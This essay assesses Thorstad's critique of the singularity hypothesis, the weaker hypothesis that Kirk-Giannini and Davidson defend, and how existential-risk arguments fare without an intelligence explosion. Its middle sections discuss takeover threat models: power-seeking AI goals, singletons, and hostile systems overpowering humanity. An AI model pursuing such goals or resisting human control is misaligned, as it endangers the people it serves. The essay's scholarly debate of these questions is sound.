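Thorstad softened several claims between the 2022 working paper and the published version of 2024. In the abstract, the "implausible growth assumptions" on which the hypothesis rests became "undersupported growth assumptions". "Very low credence" became "low credence", and he added "though others may disagree" to his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. But he made one claim in the introduction stronger. In 2022 he said he would argue that the case for the hypothesis was "surprisingly thin", and in 2024 that "the balance of evidence tells the other way", which implies that the hypothesis is improbable and not just unproven. The published paper gives good support for the view that the hypothesis is unproven, but much less for the view that it is improbable.

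Weak arguments for a claim can be some evidence against it. If an explosion were likely, able philosophers might have found better reasons for it by now. This shouldn't count for much, though, because Chalmers and Bostrom wrote before anyone could measure how well AI does AI research.

The appropriate burden of proof also depends on how the conclusion will be used. A 10% chance doesn't justify announcing that there will be an intelligence explosion, but people buy insurance against much less likely events. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad points out that this insurance costs money. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with each dollar, have moved large sums to AI safety from programmes that save a life for about $5,000. He thinks they need a high standard of evidence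 to justify that. This is a fair demand of someone choosing between the two, but the choice requires comparing costs and benefits, and a claim that is far from proven can still justify the spending.

### A weaker hypothesis

In their draft paper *Rebooting the Singularity*, announced in July 2025 (Kirk-Giannini 2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to Thorstad partly by defending a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. The weak version is, roughly, that self-improvement brings gains fast and large enough to matter for safety, without long-sustained acceleration. They argue that it is nearly as worrying as the strong version, that the arguments for it are considerably stronger, and that the objections to it are much less compelling. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and their own growth model.

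In the interview, Thorstad took the weak hypothesis to be only that AI will keep improving, not necessarily at an accelerating rate, until it reaches roughly the human level. He called this "an entirely different claim" and accused people who use the label of backing out of what they used to say. Until very recently, he said, everybody agreed that a singularity involved accelerating growth and a fundamental discontinuity in human history, and he cited the introduction to a 2012 anthology edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues.

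Not everyone had agreed, however, that a singularity requires accelerating growth. In the same year, Chalmers defined it as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, without requiring the rate to accelerate. The 2016 survey in Thorstad's working paper had already included a question about a weakened version. But Chalmers's definition did require intelligence "far above the human level", and anyone who drops that requirement as well has retreated to a weaker claim.

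The truth of the weaker claim matters more than whether it's a retreat. Thorstad says this claim needs an entirely different discussion, so he accepts that his paper doesn't refute it. He also describes a much tamer claim than the one Kirk-Giannini and Davidson need. Gradual improvement up to the human level would give people time to adapt, whereas their case depends on rapid progress after AI begins contributing to AI research.

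*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract on the same dispute, concedes more. It calls the most extreme take-offs "highly improbable", but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could produce safety-relevant changes in a short time. This grants Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's take-off in hours or days, but it isn't clear that it helps him against Chalmers, whose hundredfold rise over thirty years is hardly among the most extreme scenarios. Calling such changes "credible" is also a modest claim, since a claim can be credible, and worth preparing for, at a probability of 10%.

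Someone who defends only the weak hypothesis partly concedes Thorstad's point about growth but disputes how much follows from it. The weak version is at least as probable as the strong one, because AI improves fast enough to matter in every world where the strong version is true. The remaining question is how dangerous the world would be if only the weak version were true.

Suppose the strong version has a 5% chance of being true and would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, and there is a further 35% chance that only the weak version is true. If the weak version alone would bring a 10% risk, the total risk is 4.5%, and refuting the strong version reduces it only to about 3.7%. If the weak version alone would bring a 1% risk, refuting the strong version reduces the total from 1.35% to about 0.4%. Thorstad's objections would remove most of the estimated risk only in the second case, so Kirk-Giannini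 and Davidson's reply depends heavily on their claim that the weak version is "nearly as worrisome".

### How much growth is enough?

The best reason to believe that claim is that safety depends on how fast AI changes compared with how fast people can respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century took five years, progress would be 20 times as fast as usual, but the pace wouldn't have to rise during those years. Ord similarly warns about a constant tenfold speed-up. Forethought's list of dangers includes new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, neither of which requires a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

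However, rapid progress in AI software doesn't guarantee rapid progress in everything else. A new weapon may need materials, tests and a factory, and a would-be autocrat needs control of police and courts. If AI research ran at 20 times its usual pace for a year but laboratories and factories only doubled their pace, a century of progress in general technology would still take fifty years. Defenders of the weak hypothesis don't have to show that growth is sustained, but they do have to show that the gains reach the places where they would be dangerous.

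The claim also needs numbers. "Fast and large enough to matter for safety" defines the growth by its result, so a defender could keep lowering the required amount whenever progress disappointed. Thorstad's charge of backpedalling would then be fair. A testable version might be that AI systems will do five years' worth of AI research, at the 2024 pace, within a single year. This could turn out to be false, and it doesn't require any further acceleration once the faster pace begins.

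### What the case for existential risk loses

Much of the interest in the strong hypothesis comes from its role in an argument about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Thorstad attributes the best-known version to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It combines the singularity hypothesis with two claims about machines' goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. On this argument, a machine that far surpassed everyone else in intelligence could pursue goals that conflicted with ours, and no one could stop it.

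Neither claim about goals specifies how the machine became intelligent, so both could be true without an explosion. Thorstad doesn't deny this. He commends the attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but says they have three difficulties that the original argument does not.

Anyone who worries that one system could come to dominate the world has to explain how that would happen. Bostrom expects a fast take-off to put a single project so far ahead that it could form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to catch up and everyone has time to learn how it behaves. A slow take-off would therefore substantially weaken Bostrom's argument, but the weak hypothesis restores part of it, because a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Some dangers also don't require a singleton.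 A government that used AI to entrench itself could do lasting harm without ruling the whole world, though that might fall short of an existential catastrophe.

They also have to explain how a less powerful system could cause one. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith replaced Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with abilities such as hacking, earning money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that many disasters would leave humanity alive and able to recover. He notes growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail.

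This is the most serious of the three difficulties. A defender can point out that nuclear weapons do nothing after they explode, whereas hostile AI systems could go on acting against the survivors. A defender can also argue that a very large number of ordinary systems might together do what one superintelligence could. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that such systems would succeed against people who had noticed them, controlled the power supply, and might have AI systems of their own.

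The third difficulty is urgency. If the threat is far off, safety research on today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for making the logic-based programs of the 1980s safe would do little for neural networks. Later generations may also be richer and better informed, and so better placed to address the threat. This argument is weaker than it once was, because AI systems already do a large share of the work at the companies that build them. The argument also depends on when powerful AI arrives, not on whether an explosion follows, and even slow growth from here could produce dangerous systems within the careers of people now working on safety.

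### Danger without an explosion

Thorstad says in the interview that other arguments for worrying about AI, and the data behind them, were improving when he wrote his paper. He chose to address the singularity hypothesis because leading philosophers had defended it in enough detail for him to respond.

Steady trends alone could give many more people access to dangerous abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They cite a project that used frontier AI to find nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and draft repairs for them. An attacker could use the same ability to break in. Ordinary exponential progress would keep making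 such abilities cheaper even if the best AI systems never got any better. Defenders would benefit from lower costs too, and cheap hacking is far less severe than extinction. The example therefore shows that serious harm doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that existential catastrophe could happen without one.

A related reply is that Thorstad criticises only part of the case for catastrophic risk. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), several authors argue that people often misread this case as one chain of events in which every link has to hold. They prefer to set out many separate paths to disaster. Three independent paths with a 10% chance each would give a total risk of about 27%, and ruling one out would reduce it to 19%. Real paths are unlikely to be independent, though. If most of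 them require AI systems that both want to overpower humanity and are able to, doubts about that ability lower the estimated risk from most of the paths at once.

In the interview, Thorstad describes a further consequence for how much preventing a catastrophe would be worth. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often assume that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. He says the most popular reason for expecting this fall is that superintelligent AI would protect us, which again relies on the singularity hypothesis.

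The value of preventing extinction this century depends heavily on this assumption. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add just one. If the risk instead falls ten-thousandfold after this century, eliminating this century's risk would add about 10,000 centuries. Without the strong hypothesis, longtermists need another reason to expect such a fall, or their case for putting AI risk ahead of everything else becomes much weaker. People who worry about AI for the sake of those alive today don't need to expect such a fall, because a catastrophe this century could kill billions of people however short the future would otherwise have been.
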